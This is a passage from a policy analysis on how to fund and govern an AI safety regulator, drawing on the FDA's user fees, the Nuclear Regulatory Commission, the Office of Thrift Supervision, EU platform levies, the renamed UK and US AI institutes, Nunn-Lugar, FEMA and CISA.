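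Elected politicians have less control over an agency when they cannot easily cut its budget. The yearly vote is their simplest way to make it explain itself, and the threat of a cut often brings changes that a hearing would not. Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent in the CFPB case that standing funding let a powerful agency escape this control. Supporters of an AI regulator should take the objection seriously, because such a body could waste money on poor tests or block useful products for bad reasons, and the people who wanted it changed would then have to pass a new law.

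One compromise is to protect only part of the budget. If an AI testing body needed $50 million a year, a permanent law could provide $30 million for its core staff and laboratories, and Congress could vote on the other $20 million each year. Legislators who disliked its recent work could still cut the yearly money, but if Congress forgot about the body, the permanent money would keep the main tests going. The right split would depend on how much of the body's work would be hard to restart.

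Multi-year funds with an end date are easier to defend as democratic, but like sunset clauses, they can expire at a bad time for renewal. A five-year AI fund that began in 2027 would run out in 2032, perhaps during a lull. By then, a body that has not needed annual funding votes may also have few supporters in Congress, since members have had no reason to learn what it does.

Overlapping commitments keep a body's funding from ending all at once. If Congress votes each year on the budget for two years later, as it did for public broadcasting, a refusal leaves the body two years to win back support or hand over its work properly. Britain's Treasury planned in 2025 to hold a spending review every two years, each setting day-to-day budgets for at least three, so that a new settlement would begin before the old one ended. On that timetable the next review falls in 2027. If ministers postponed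 it until the present settlement was about to expire in March 2029, they would be deciding AISI's budget months before the last possible date for a general election.

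## Do industry fees free a regulator or bind it to those who pay?

Industry fees can keep a regulator funded through years when politicians forget about it. They do little to protect it from a government that wants to shrink it, because ministers or legislators usually still decide how much it may collect or spend. Whether the firms that pay gain control over the regulator depends mostly on the terms of payment. The worst American case of such control was a savings-bank regulator that lost a firm's fees if the firm moved to another supervisor.

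### What a slow year does to fee income

Suppose an AI safety body costs $100 million a year to run and charges developers $5 million for each model it reviews. In a year with 20 reviews, the fees cover its costs. If developers submit only 10 models the next year, it collects $50 million but still costs $100 million to run. It could double the fee to $10 million, but developers who can avoid a review would then have more reason to do so.

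Under an assessment, the same body could divide its costs of 100 equally among five firms, which would each owe 20 however many models they released. If two of the firms went out of business, the other three would each owe about 33. In general, when firms that pay a share *s* of the total (here 0.4) leave, each remaining bill is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). The body would still receive 100, but the three remaining firms would have a much stronger reason to complain about what it costs.

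A body that charges per review could lose half its income in an AI slowdown, because developers would probably release fewer new models. Politicians could be losing interest at the same time, so they might not replace the lost income. The body's work would not fall by half, since people would still be using the models it had already reviewed.

Combining the two charges would reduce the loss when there are fewer reviews. If the body raised 80 from an assessment and 20 from reviews at 1 each, ten fewer reviews would reduce its income by only 10. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has split its drug fees this way since 2017, when Congress decided that 80% should come from annual charges on approved medicines and 20% from new applications.

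### Drug reviews: fees in exchange for deadlines

In the 1980s, patients and drug companies complained that FDA took too long to decide on new medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies and use the money to hire more reviewers. The law also required FDA and industry representatives to agree on the performance goals that the fees would support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). FDA promised to decide on nine in ten applications within six months for medicines that offered a major advance and within twelve months for others, which was shortened to ten months after 1997.

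The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Americans later than people in other countries. The extra staff and the deadlines arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

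An earlier Congressional Research Service briefing found that by 2012 the fees provided 52% of the money for FDA's human drugs programme and paid for more than 2,000 full-time jobs. The fees still provide most of the programme's money.

Congress tried to keep the fees from replacing public money. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that FDA can collect and spend them only under certain legal conditions. Among these, Congress must appropriate at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, and FDA must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did that year, both adjusted for inflation. If Congress cut the appropriation below the required level, FDA would lose the fees too, which gives drug companies a reason to lobby against the cut.

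However, this floor rises only with prices. Suppose public funding stays at 100 in real terms while the cost of reviewing drugs rises from 100 to 300. Fees would have to cover the other 200, so industry would pay two-thirds of the cost without Congress breaking the rule. An AI safety law could avoid this by tying the floor to the fees, for example by requiring one dollar of public money for every dollar from industry. But if Congress refused to match the fees, the body would have less public money and less fee money.

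The fees also influenced which parts of the FDA grew. Until 2002 the agency could spend them only on work done before a medicine was approved, so its monitoring of medicines already on sale depended on public money. Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. An AI body with a similar restriction could become very good at testing new models while neglecting those already in use, which would be particularly bad in a slowdown.

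Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and FDA's current authority to collect them ends on 30 September 2027. Lawmakers have renewed it six times since 1992, under both parties. The sunset clause has been fairly harmless here because renewal doesn't depend on public interest in drug safety. The companies that pay the fees want reviews to continue because they would lose sales if reviews stopped.

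In return, industry helps to shape each renewal. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes the "commitment letter" in which FDA sets out, before anyone drafts the bill, what it will do in exchange for the fees. The letter for the current period promised new types of meetings with companies, more than 200 extra review staff and greater use of data from everyday medical care. FDA also has to consult patient and consumer groups, but they have no money to offer or withhold.

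Congress then receives a largely finished package shortly before the fees expire. Past renewals have changed much more than the fees, including the evidence FDA requires to approve a drug. Some of these changes probably helped patients, so industry's role in the negotiations does not by itself prove capture. But the negotiations regularly let companies ask for changes when the agency needs their support.

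### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

The FDA offers an unusually good test of how a fee agreement affects a regulator's decisions, because researchers can compare reviews from before and after 1992 and track what later happened to the drugs. Daniel Carpenter, who studies agency reputation, published the first such study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, counting how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a *black-box warning*, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

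Carpenter and his colleagues first reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result considerably.

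*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used more years of data, covering 1,034 drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and looked first at timing. After the fee law took effect, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in its fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold. Approvals did not bunch like this before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month also rose, which is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when FDA acted.

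In the study's safety analysis of 337 drugs from after 1992, those that FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The researchers accounted for each drug's disease area, urgency and novelty, and for its maker's experience with FDA. They suspect that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions about labels and risk management.

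Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. A confounder here might be anything that makes a drug both slower to review and more dangerous, such as ambiguous trial results. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. So the evidence that deadlines shifted approvals is much stronger than the evidence that they harmed patients.

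Deadlines can rush approvals even when no fees are involved. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. The regulators had no explicit quotas. These findings make it more plausible that FDA's deadlines harm safety, but they also suggest that most of the harm comes from the deadlines, regardless of who funds the regulator.

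A fee may add to the pressure by putting an agency's income at risk. No law forces the FDA to meet its review goals, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing them could have cost it tens of millions of dollars for staff. Because a missed deadline is obvious at once and a bad approval may take years to come to light, an agency worried about next year's budget will tend to meet its deadlines at the risk of more bad approvals.

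FDA doesn't have to approve drugs to get paid. A rejection also meets the deadline, and reviewers can send an application back for more evidence. The agreement may still have been a good one despite the higher rate of safety problems, because patients who got an effective drug a year earlier benefited. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm. An AI regulator would face a harder version of this trade-off. A drug company can recall its pills, but a developer can't recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them.

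### Nuclear reactors: payers who can't leave

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. In 1990 Congress told it to recover almost all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress later reduced the target to 90%, but in December 2018 it passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget, apart from the cost of certain activities.

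The NRC combines a user fee with an assessment. Applicants pay for every hour that staff spend on their case, and annual fees on licence holders make up the rest. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports that the NRC's proposal for the 2026 fiscal year expected $189.4 million from service fees and $630.3 million from annual fees. Annual fees would bring in 77% of the total, close to FDA's proportion, so a year with few new applications would have a limited effect on the NRC's income.

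No company can run a power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so none can threaten to take its fees to another regulator. Constellation Energy operates more than a fifth of the country's reactors and presumably pays a large share of the annual fees. This gives it influence in Washington, but a strict NRC decision would not reduce those fees unless it led a plant to close.

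About a dozen reactors did close for other reasons between 2013 and 2022, many because they could not compete with cheap gas. As in the invented example, those still open faced a larger share of the costs. In response, the 2018 law capped the annual fee for each reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The cap protected the remaining payers, but further closures could now force the NRC to cut spending.

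In 2024 the ADVANCE Act changed the fees again to encourage new reactor designs. It created a lower hourly rate for companies applying, or preparing to apply, to build advanced reactors. From October 2025 they paid $148 an hour for certain work instead of $318, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025). The 2026 rates are $154 and $337, so an applicant whose review needs 10,000 hours at the lower rate saves $1.83 million. The lower rate excludes some of the NRC's overheads, which taxpayers cover.

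Hourly billing works almost the opposite way from the FDA's agreement. A slow review brings the NRC more money, and the applicant has a reason to hurry it along. The NRC doesn't charge for a first introductory meeting, but it starts billing once the discussion turns technical. A small company might put off raising a difficult safety question to save money. An AI testing body that charged by the hour could likewise discourage developers from talking to it early, while they can still fix a flaw cheaply.

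The NRC has recently tied its fees more closely to the speed of its reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed deadlines, with no more than 18 months for a decision on a new reactor, and to enforce them with caps on the total it can charge in hourly fees. Under its final fee rule of June 2026, applicants know in advance the most they could pay, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026). Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can't charge the applicant for extra hours. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, complained that the NRC based the proposed caps only on past costs, without considering fairness or the public value of the work. It is too early to know whether the caps will affect safety, because few reviews have run under them.

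These changes came from Congress and the president, who still control the NRC's money even though industry supplies most of it. Congress votes on the agency's budget every year ($971.5 million for 2026), so the NRC cannot spend its fees freely. The fees spare taxpayers most of the cost, which may make cutting the agency's budget less tempting.

An AI safety law could usefully include a similar list of excluded activities. Congress uses public money for some work that benefits no particular licence holder, including university research and preparing rules for advanced reactors. AI developers might object to paying for research into dangers that no current model poses, or for help with investigating a foreign rival's model. If a law funds such work separately, developers have less reason to fight over it each time the body bills them.

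### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions failed. The OTS chartered and supervised *thrifts*, banks that specialise in home loans, and funded itself by charging them assessments that rose with their size. A thrift that disliked the OTS could apply for a different charter and move to another regulator, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised national banks. It would then pay its assessments to the new regulator instead.

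Banks also moved in the other direction. Countrywide, the nation's largest mortgage lender, decided to give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that some people considered the thrift regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, more tolerant. The agency listed the move among the major developments in its western region.

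The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, held more than $188 billion in deposits. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised 829 institutions, but Washington Mutual alone provided 12.2% of its budget in 2008, according to the office's own fact sheet. If Washington Mutual had left and the office had kept its budget, the other thrifts' bills would have had to rise by about 14% (1/0.878). If their bills had stayed the same and the office had cut all its costs in proportion, it would have lost nearly 130 of its 1,055 employees.

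Between 2004 and 2008, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision repeatedly found serious problems with Washington Mutual's lending, appraisals and risk management, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The bank promised to correct them but didn't, and the office took no enforcement action to make it do so until the bank was losing billions of dollars. On 7 September 2008 the office issued memorandums of understanding, which are informal agreements, to the bank and its parent company. The bank failed on 25 September, in the largest bank failure in American history. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank*, by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), concluded that the office's two informal actions of 2008 had lacked the substance to make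 the bank act.

The office also resisted examinations by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. National Mortgage News' *WaMu Policing Slammed in Senate Hearing* reported the subcommittee's finding that the office had viewed Washington Mutual as a "constituent". *Neglect and Inaction*, a critical study by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argues that regulators funded by fees were reluctant to do anything that might make a bank switch charters.

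This explanation fits the Washington Mutual case, but the case can't prove it. The office might have been lenient because its leaders believed in light regulation, or because rising house prices made everyone too optimistic. Treasury OIG told the Senate that the OCC had also often seen warning signs and acted too late. The OCC was also funded by assessments and competed for charters, so comparing the two regulators can't separate the effect of the fees from a wider failure of bank supervision.

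The FDIC is a better comparison, because industry pays for it too. Banks fund it through insurance premiums, which they cannot escape by switching between national and thrift charters. The FDIC's insurance fund covers losses on insured deposits when a bank fails, so it had a financial reason to worry about Washington Mutual, and it pushed harder than the thrift regulator did. But the inspectors general found that the risks it had noticed did not raise the bank's premiums. A regulator funded by industry could still be tougher, at least where the bank could not avoid paying it and the bank's failure would cost it money.

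Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 reform of financial regulation after the crisis. Most of the office's staff and duties moved to the OCC the following year. Assessments had given the OTS a reliable income for two decades, but its leniency towards its largest payer helped destroy its reputation and the case for keeping it.

### Europe's levy on large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, large platforms cannot choose their regulator. The European Commission supervises any platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges it a yearly fee to cover the cost. Each platform's share depends on its number of users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). A company can avoid the fee only by losing users or leaving the European market, not by moving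 its headquarters.

The law also limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income, so one that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. A company that made a loss would pay nothing, however many people used its platform. Meta and TikTok complained that this was unfair to profitable companies, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). A similar limit would be a poor choice for AI, because a frontier developer can lose money for years while it trains very capable models. A levy based on revenue or computing spending would still charge such a developer.

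Both companies challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions. The court held in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that the Commission should have put the method in a *delegated act*, a general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can block.

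The Commission kept the money for the time being, because the court left the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, to give the Commission time to correct the method and issue new ones. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, as Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, a tiny sum for the company, which suggests that it cared about more than the amount.

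An order to repay a year's fees could be much more serious for an AI regulator than for the Commission, which has a large general budget to fall back on. A small regulator with no other income would need a reserve, or a law that let it keep collecting fees while it corrected a mistake. Writing the fee formula into the original law would also leave payers less to challenge.

### The Office of Financial Research

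A fee that firms can't avoid may still fail to protect the agency it funds. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to look for dangers building up in the financial system. Its founders wanted to keep it out of the annual budget vote, according to Notes on the Crises (2025), so they let it charge the largest banks and other financial companies that regulators consider important to the whole system. But they placed it inside the Treasury and told its director to consult the Treasury secretary on the budget.

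Opponents in Congress tried several times to remove the Office of Financial Research's funding. Greg Feldberg of the Yale School of Management writes in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that early versions of the 2025 Republican budget law would have eliminated the office, until the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, blocked the provision. The Treasury then achieved much of the same result on its own. The office's budget documents show the levy falling from $94.2 million in 2025 to an expected $52 million in 2027. Staff were to fall from the equivalent of 189 full-time employees to 72.

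The Treasury said it wanted to make the office more efficient. In March 2026 the office told employees that more layoffs were necessary because the Treasury had decided to shrink the office's budget. Government Executive (2026) pointed out that these cuts do not reduce the deficit, because banks pay for the office. The savings go to some of the largest financial companies in the country.

The planned reorganisation keeps a research centre and a data centre because the statute requires them. As with the pandemic preparedness office, the law protected the structure but set no minimum for staff. A bill that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in January 2026 would set minimum levels for the office's budget and staffing and give the director sole control over both, according to Congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). The experience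 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that sole control would help only while the director wanted the office to work.

Banks had little reason to defend the office. It warns regulators about dangers to the whole financial system, and no single bank needs those warnings to do business. Drug companies, by contrast, lobby for the FDA's fees because they cannot sell a new medicine without a review. Companies seem to defend a fee most strongly when they get something valuable for it, but they are then also most likely to bargain over what they get. An AI body that issued decisions developers needed would have better defenders than one that only watched for danger, but it would have to guard more carefully against developers' influence.

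### When fees lead to capture

A strict decision against a firm costs a regulator an average of *q* × *s* × *B*, where *q* is the chance that the firm responds by moving to another regulator, *s* is the share of the budget it pays and *B* is the whole budget. In the invented body with a budget of 100 and five equal payers, a firm with a 50% chance of leaving creates an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. If the firm paid only 1% of the budget, the expected loss would be 0.5. If it had no other regulator to go to, *q* and the expected loss would both be zero, even if it paid half the budget.

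The danger is therefore greatest when firms can choose their regulator and one of them pays a large share. The OTS had both problems. Frontier AI has so few large developers that any body they pay for will probably depend heavily on one or two of them. Lawmakers can't do much about that, so they should focus on making it hard for developers to leave, for instance by charging every developer that sells models in the country, wherever it is based. New York plans to charge large developers for its AI office, but it has less protection than a national government would, because a developer could give up one state's customers more easily than the whole country's.

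Testing institutes that rely on voluntary agreements should be especially wary of fees, because a developer that disliked a finding could both stop paying and withdraw its models from testing. Public money is safer for these institutes until a law makes testing compulsory.

A legislature can also separate fees from the regulator's budget. If fees go to the treasury and the regulator receives a fixed amount from general funds under a permanent law, the government loses money when a payer leaves, but the regulator's income doesn't change. The regulator then has no financial reason to please a large payer. However, the government has a direct interest in keeping that payer, and ministers may pressure the regulator to avoid driving it away.

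Even a firm that can't leave may bargain over the terms of its fee, so it matters who negotiates them. If developers and the regulator agree a fee package every five years, developers can ask for easier tests in return for supporting it. A formula in the law gives them fewer chances to ask, and an independent auditor could check that charges match costs. But formulas go out of date, and a complete ban on talks with industry would deprive the regulator of useful information about how long tests take. It would probably be enough to let the two sides discuss costs and staffing, but not the content of the tests, and to publish the minutes.

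Speed is harder to keep out of a fee agreement because it is what most firms want to buy. A safer arrangement would use the fees to hire enough staff for quick reviews, without making any of the regulator's income depend on meeting deadlines. The regulator could still publish how long its reviews take. It should also be able to pause a review deadline when a test reveals a serious problem, and it should record how often it later corrects a decision, so that outsiders can compare speed with accuracy.

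Public funding also gives industry influence, as the Securities and Exchange Commission found when Congress threatened its budget. A levy that firms cannot avoid, set by a formula they do not negotiate, might well leave a regulator more independent of industry than an annual budget vote would. The regulator would still be vulnerable to a hostile government, and few of the firms paying the levy would object to cuts if they got nothing they valued from its work.

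## Does a national security mission protect safety work or displace it?

A national security mission helps a public body survive years when politicians have lost interest in its subject. It protects the body much less against a president who dislikes it, and it can pull money and staff away from dangers that don't come from an enemy.

### The case for a security mission

A testing office that costs $50 million a year would take up 4% of a science agency's $1.25 billion budget, so the agency's head would consider cutting it whenever money was short. The same office would take up less than 0.01% of the American defence budget, which is more than $900 billion.

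Security spending also tends to have support from both parties. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, and members often attach small programmes to it, although a separate law funds them. Defence and intelligence committees follow the work all year and hear about threats the press never reports, so their interest depends less on news coverage. A minister willing to close an office that studies AI's effects on society may hesitate to close one that warns the intelligence services about biological weapons, because an attack might follow.

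### Two institutes change their names

Britain was the first country to put "security" in the name of its AI institute. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change" (reprinted by ADS, a defence industry trade body, as *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

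This was only partly true. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, he wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it had invited grant applications on social harms. Now the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department were handling those subjects, for example through a scheme that supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

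The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The institute kept working on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the government promised closer ties with the security services.

The new name led some observers to think the institute had dropped more of its work than it had. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of AI escaping human control. According to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told MPs ten days after the Munich speech that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment,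 the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The institute therefore kept its work on extreme risks after the change but dropped its work on bias.

The American change went further. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute CAISI and kept it inside NIST. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Neither bias nor loss of human control appears in its list of tasks.

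Several of the new tasks have more to do with international competition than with safety. The center must assess how the United States compares with its rivals, look for backdoors in their AI systems and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the center was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

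It is hard to credit the security mission with saving either institute. The British institute was probably not in danger, since ministers had recently talked about establishing it in law. The American one was more exposed. It had no statute, and in January 2025 Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI. Giving the institute a new name and mission let his administration keep its testers while rejecting Biden's policy.

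According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, attributed the institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Any one of these sources of support might have been enough without the security label. Security work had not saved the Cyber Safety Review Board from the same administration a few months earlier.

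### Defence money for Soviet weapons

The United States has paid for prevention out of its defence budget before, on a much larger scale. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. They proposed helping it and its successor states guard and destroy the weapons. The Senate agreed in November by 86 votes to 8, and Congress let the Pentagon use $400 million for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. That was about 0.14% of the year's defence budget.

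Opponents called the plan foreign aid and argued that it would free Moscow to spend its own money on new weapons. Joe Biden, then a senator, replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". Members of Congress repeated the opponents' argument for the next two decades but approved most of the money that presidents requested.

The sense of crisis passed in 1992 and 1993, before the programme had achieved much. American agencies were slow to coordinate, and they could not spend money in a country until it agreed on the legal status of their staff. A programme that depended on public alarm might have ended then, but annual funding grew to about $1 billion across the Defense, Energy and State departments, and total funding passed $13 billion by 2012.

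Supporters found new security reasons for the programme as the old ones faded. They worried about chaos in the Soviet Union in the early 1990s, about smugglers and terrorists by the middle of the decade, and almost entirely about terrorists after September 2001. Even so, George W. Bush's first budget, in early 2001, cut the Pentagon's share by nearly 10%.

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency managed the programme and published its results in the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). By the end of May 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate 7,616 of about 13,300 nuclear warheads, 82% of its target for 2018. It had also helped to destroy 926 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus no longer had any nuclear weapons. Arms treaties required Russia to scrap some of these weapons anyway, so the programme was not responsible for all of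 the reductions. But Russia's economy was very weak in the 1990s, and Russia would probably have scrapped the weapons more slowly without help.

The programme began to decline in Russia when Moscow announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the underlying agreement. A narrower agreement replaced it in June 2013, Horner and Collina reported in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*. The two countries would keep securing nuclear material together, but Russia would destroy its missiles and chemical weapons without American help.

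Russian media reported that Moscow no longer needed the money and did not want to reveal sensitive information. Russia also disliked the old agreement's liability terms, which shielded the American government and its contractors from almost all claims for accidents. Most of the remaining cooperation ended in late 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Defence money had sustained the programme in Washington for more than 20 years, but it did not make the Russian military comfortable with American visitors.

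Nunn-Lugar is a favourable case for the security approach because the Pentagon also wanted the preventive work done. Fewer loose warheads meant a safer world and a weaker potential enemy. In AI testing, safety and security goals overlap in a similar way when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but much less when a model might deny people loans unfairly.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

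The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters, shows what can happen when the overlap is smaller. In the 1980s it concentrated on preparing for nuclear war, and after its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. James Lee Witt, who became director in 1993, put natural disasters first and restored the agency's reputation. In March 2003 FEMA lost its independence when it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the September 2001 attacks.

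The law still made FEMA responsible for disasters of every kind, but in July 2005 GAO reported that nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders, such as firefighters and ambulance crews, was for programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios described attacks. Some of this spending also helped with natural disasters, since GAO judged that 30 of the 36 essential skills were useful in both kinds of emergency.

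FEMA also lost its preparedness grants to another office in the department. In 2004 officials ran an exercise in which a fictional Hurricane Pam flooded New Orleans, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up planning. In July 2005 the association of state emergency managers warned Congress that the department was neglecting natural hazards. Hurricane Katrina struck the following month and killed more than 1,300 people. A Senate investigation later found that over 15% of FEMA's posts had been vacant for more than a year before the storm.

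The merger was one of several causes of the poor response to Katrina. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little experience of emergencies before he joined the agency, and state and city officials also made serious mistakes. In early 2001, before the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration had already decided to end a programme that helped towns prepare for natural disasters. These other factors make it impossible to say how many lives an independent FEMA would have saved. The evidence that the department's priorities had shifted is stronger, because GAO documented the grants before Katrina.

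In 2006 Congress returned most preparedness work to FEMA but kept the agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It barred the department's secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions or diverting its resources to other parts of the department, and required future FEMA heads to have experience in emergency management. Congress could easily have included such protections in the 2002 law that moved FEMA into the department. A law for an AI institute could similarly stop ministers from moving its accident researchers to intelligence work.

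### Cuts at the cyber agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a security mission and a statute, which Congress passed in 2018. It protects civilian government networks and helps companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services. In 2020 its first director, Christopher Krebs, publicly rejected claims that the presidential election had been stolen, and Trump fired him (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*).

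About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the agency's staff, left in the first months of Trump's second term. Around 600 of them accepted a buyout, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's posts from 3,732 to 2,649. Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025) reported that the administration also decided in December 2025 to end extra pay that covered nearly half the employees. Critics had some reason to attack the extra pay, because it had gone to people without critical cyber skills.

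The agency's work suffered. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* described closed divisions and unanswered requests for help, and found organisations turning to consultants and industry alliances instead. Some interviewees thought the agency had needed reform, but many of those believed the cuts had gone much too far. In November 2025 the agency's acting director told staff that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, according to a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive.

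CISA's place in the Department of Homeland Security then exposed it to a dispute over immigration enforcement. Some Democrats wanted limits on that enforcement before they would fund the department, which had a 76-day shutdown in 2026. CISA's staffing fell to about 40% for part of that time, and the law barred it from much of its usual contact with companies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Barred From Key Cyber Outreach During Shutdown, Official Warns*. The acting director, Nick Andersen, said six technical experts had resigned in a single day.

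By the summer the administration was trying to rebuild CISA. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported plans in June to fill 329 critical posts, while the homeland security secretary thought the agency needed about 600 more people. Both parties had complained about the cuts, and a presidential order on AI security had given the agency new work. On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected over 400 more and could ignore the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

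Members of Congress had heard at a hearing six days earlier that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Even if all the expected recruits arrive and nobody else leaves, it will be several hundred short of its old size. Although CISA is recruiting, the administration proposes cutting about $700 million and 900 jobs in its 2027 budget proposal, where it also accuses the agency of acting as a hub for censorship, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

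The cuts to CISA came from hostility more than neglect, so they don't disprove the claim that a security mission protects an agency when public attention fades. They do show that a president can cut a security agency heavily while hackers are attacking the country. The mission probably helped CISA afterwards, because the government found that it needed the agency's work. The White House pandemic office, by contrast, got one new employee after a year with none. But CISA's experienced staff may not return, and *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that lawmakers still knew little about how the agency was replacing their knowledge.

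### What secrecy costs a testing institute

Some AI test results should stay secret. A report that explains exactly how a model helped a tester design a dangerous virus would be useful to a terrorist. But security agencies often classify much more than the dangerous details, so outsiders cannot check whether the tests were any good or whether the government acted on them.

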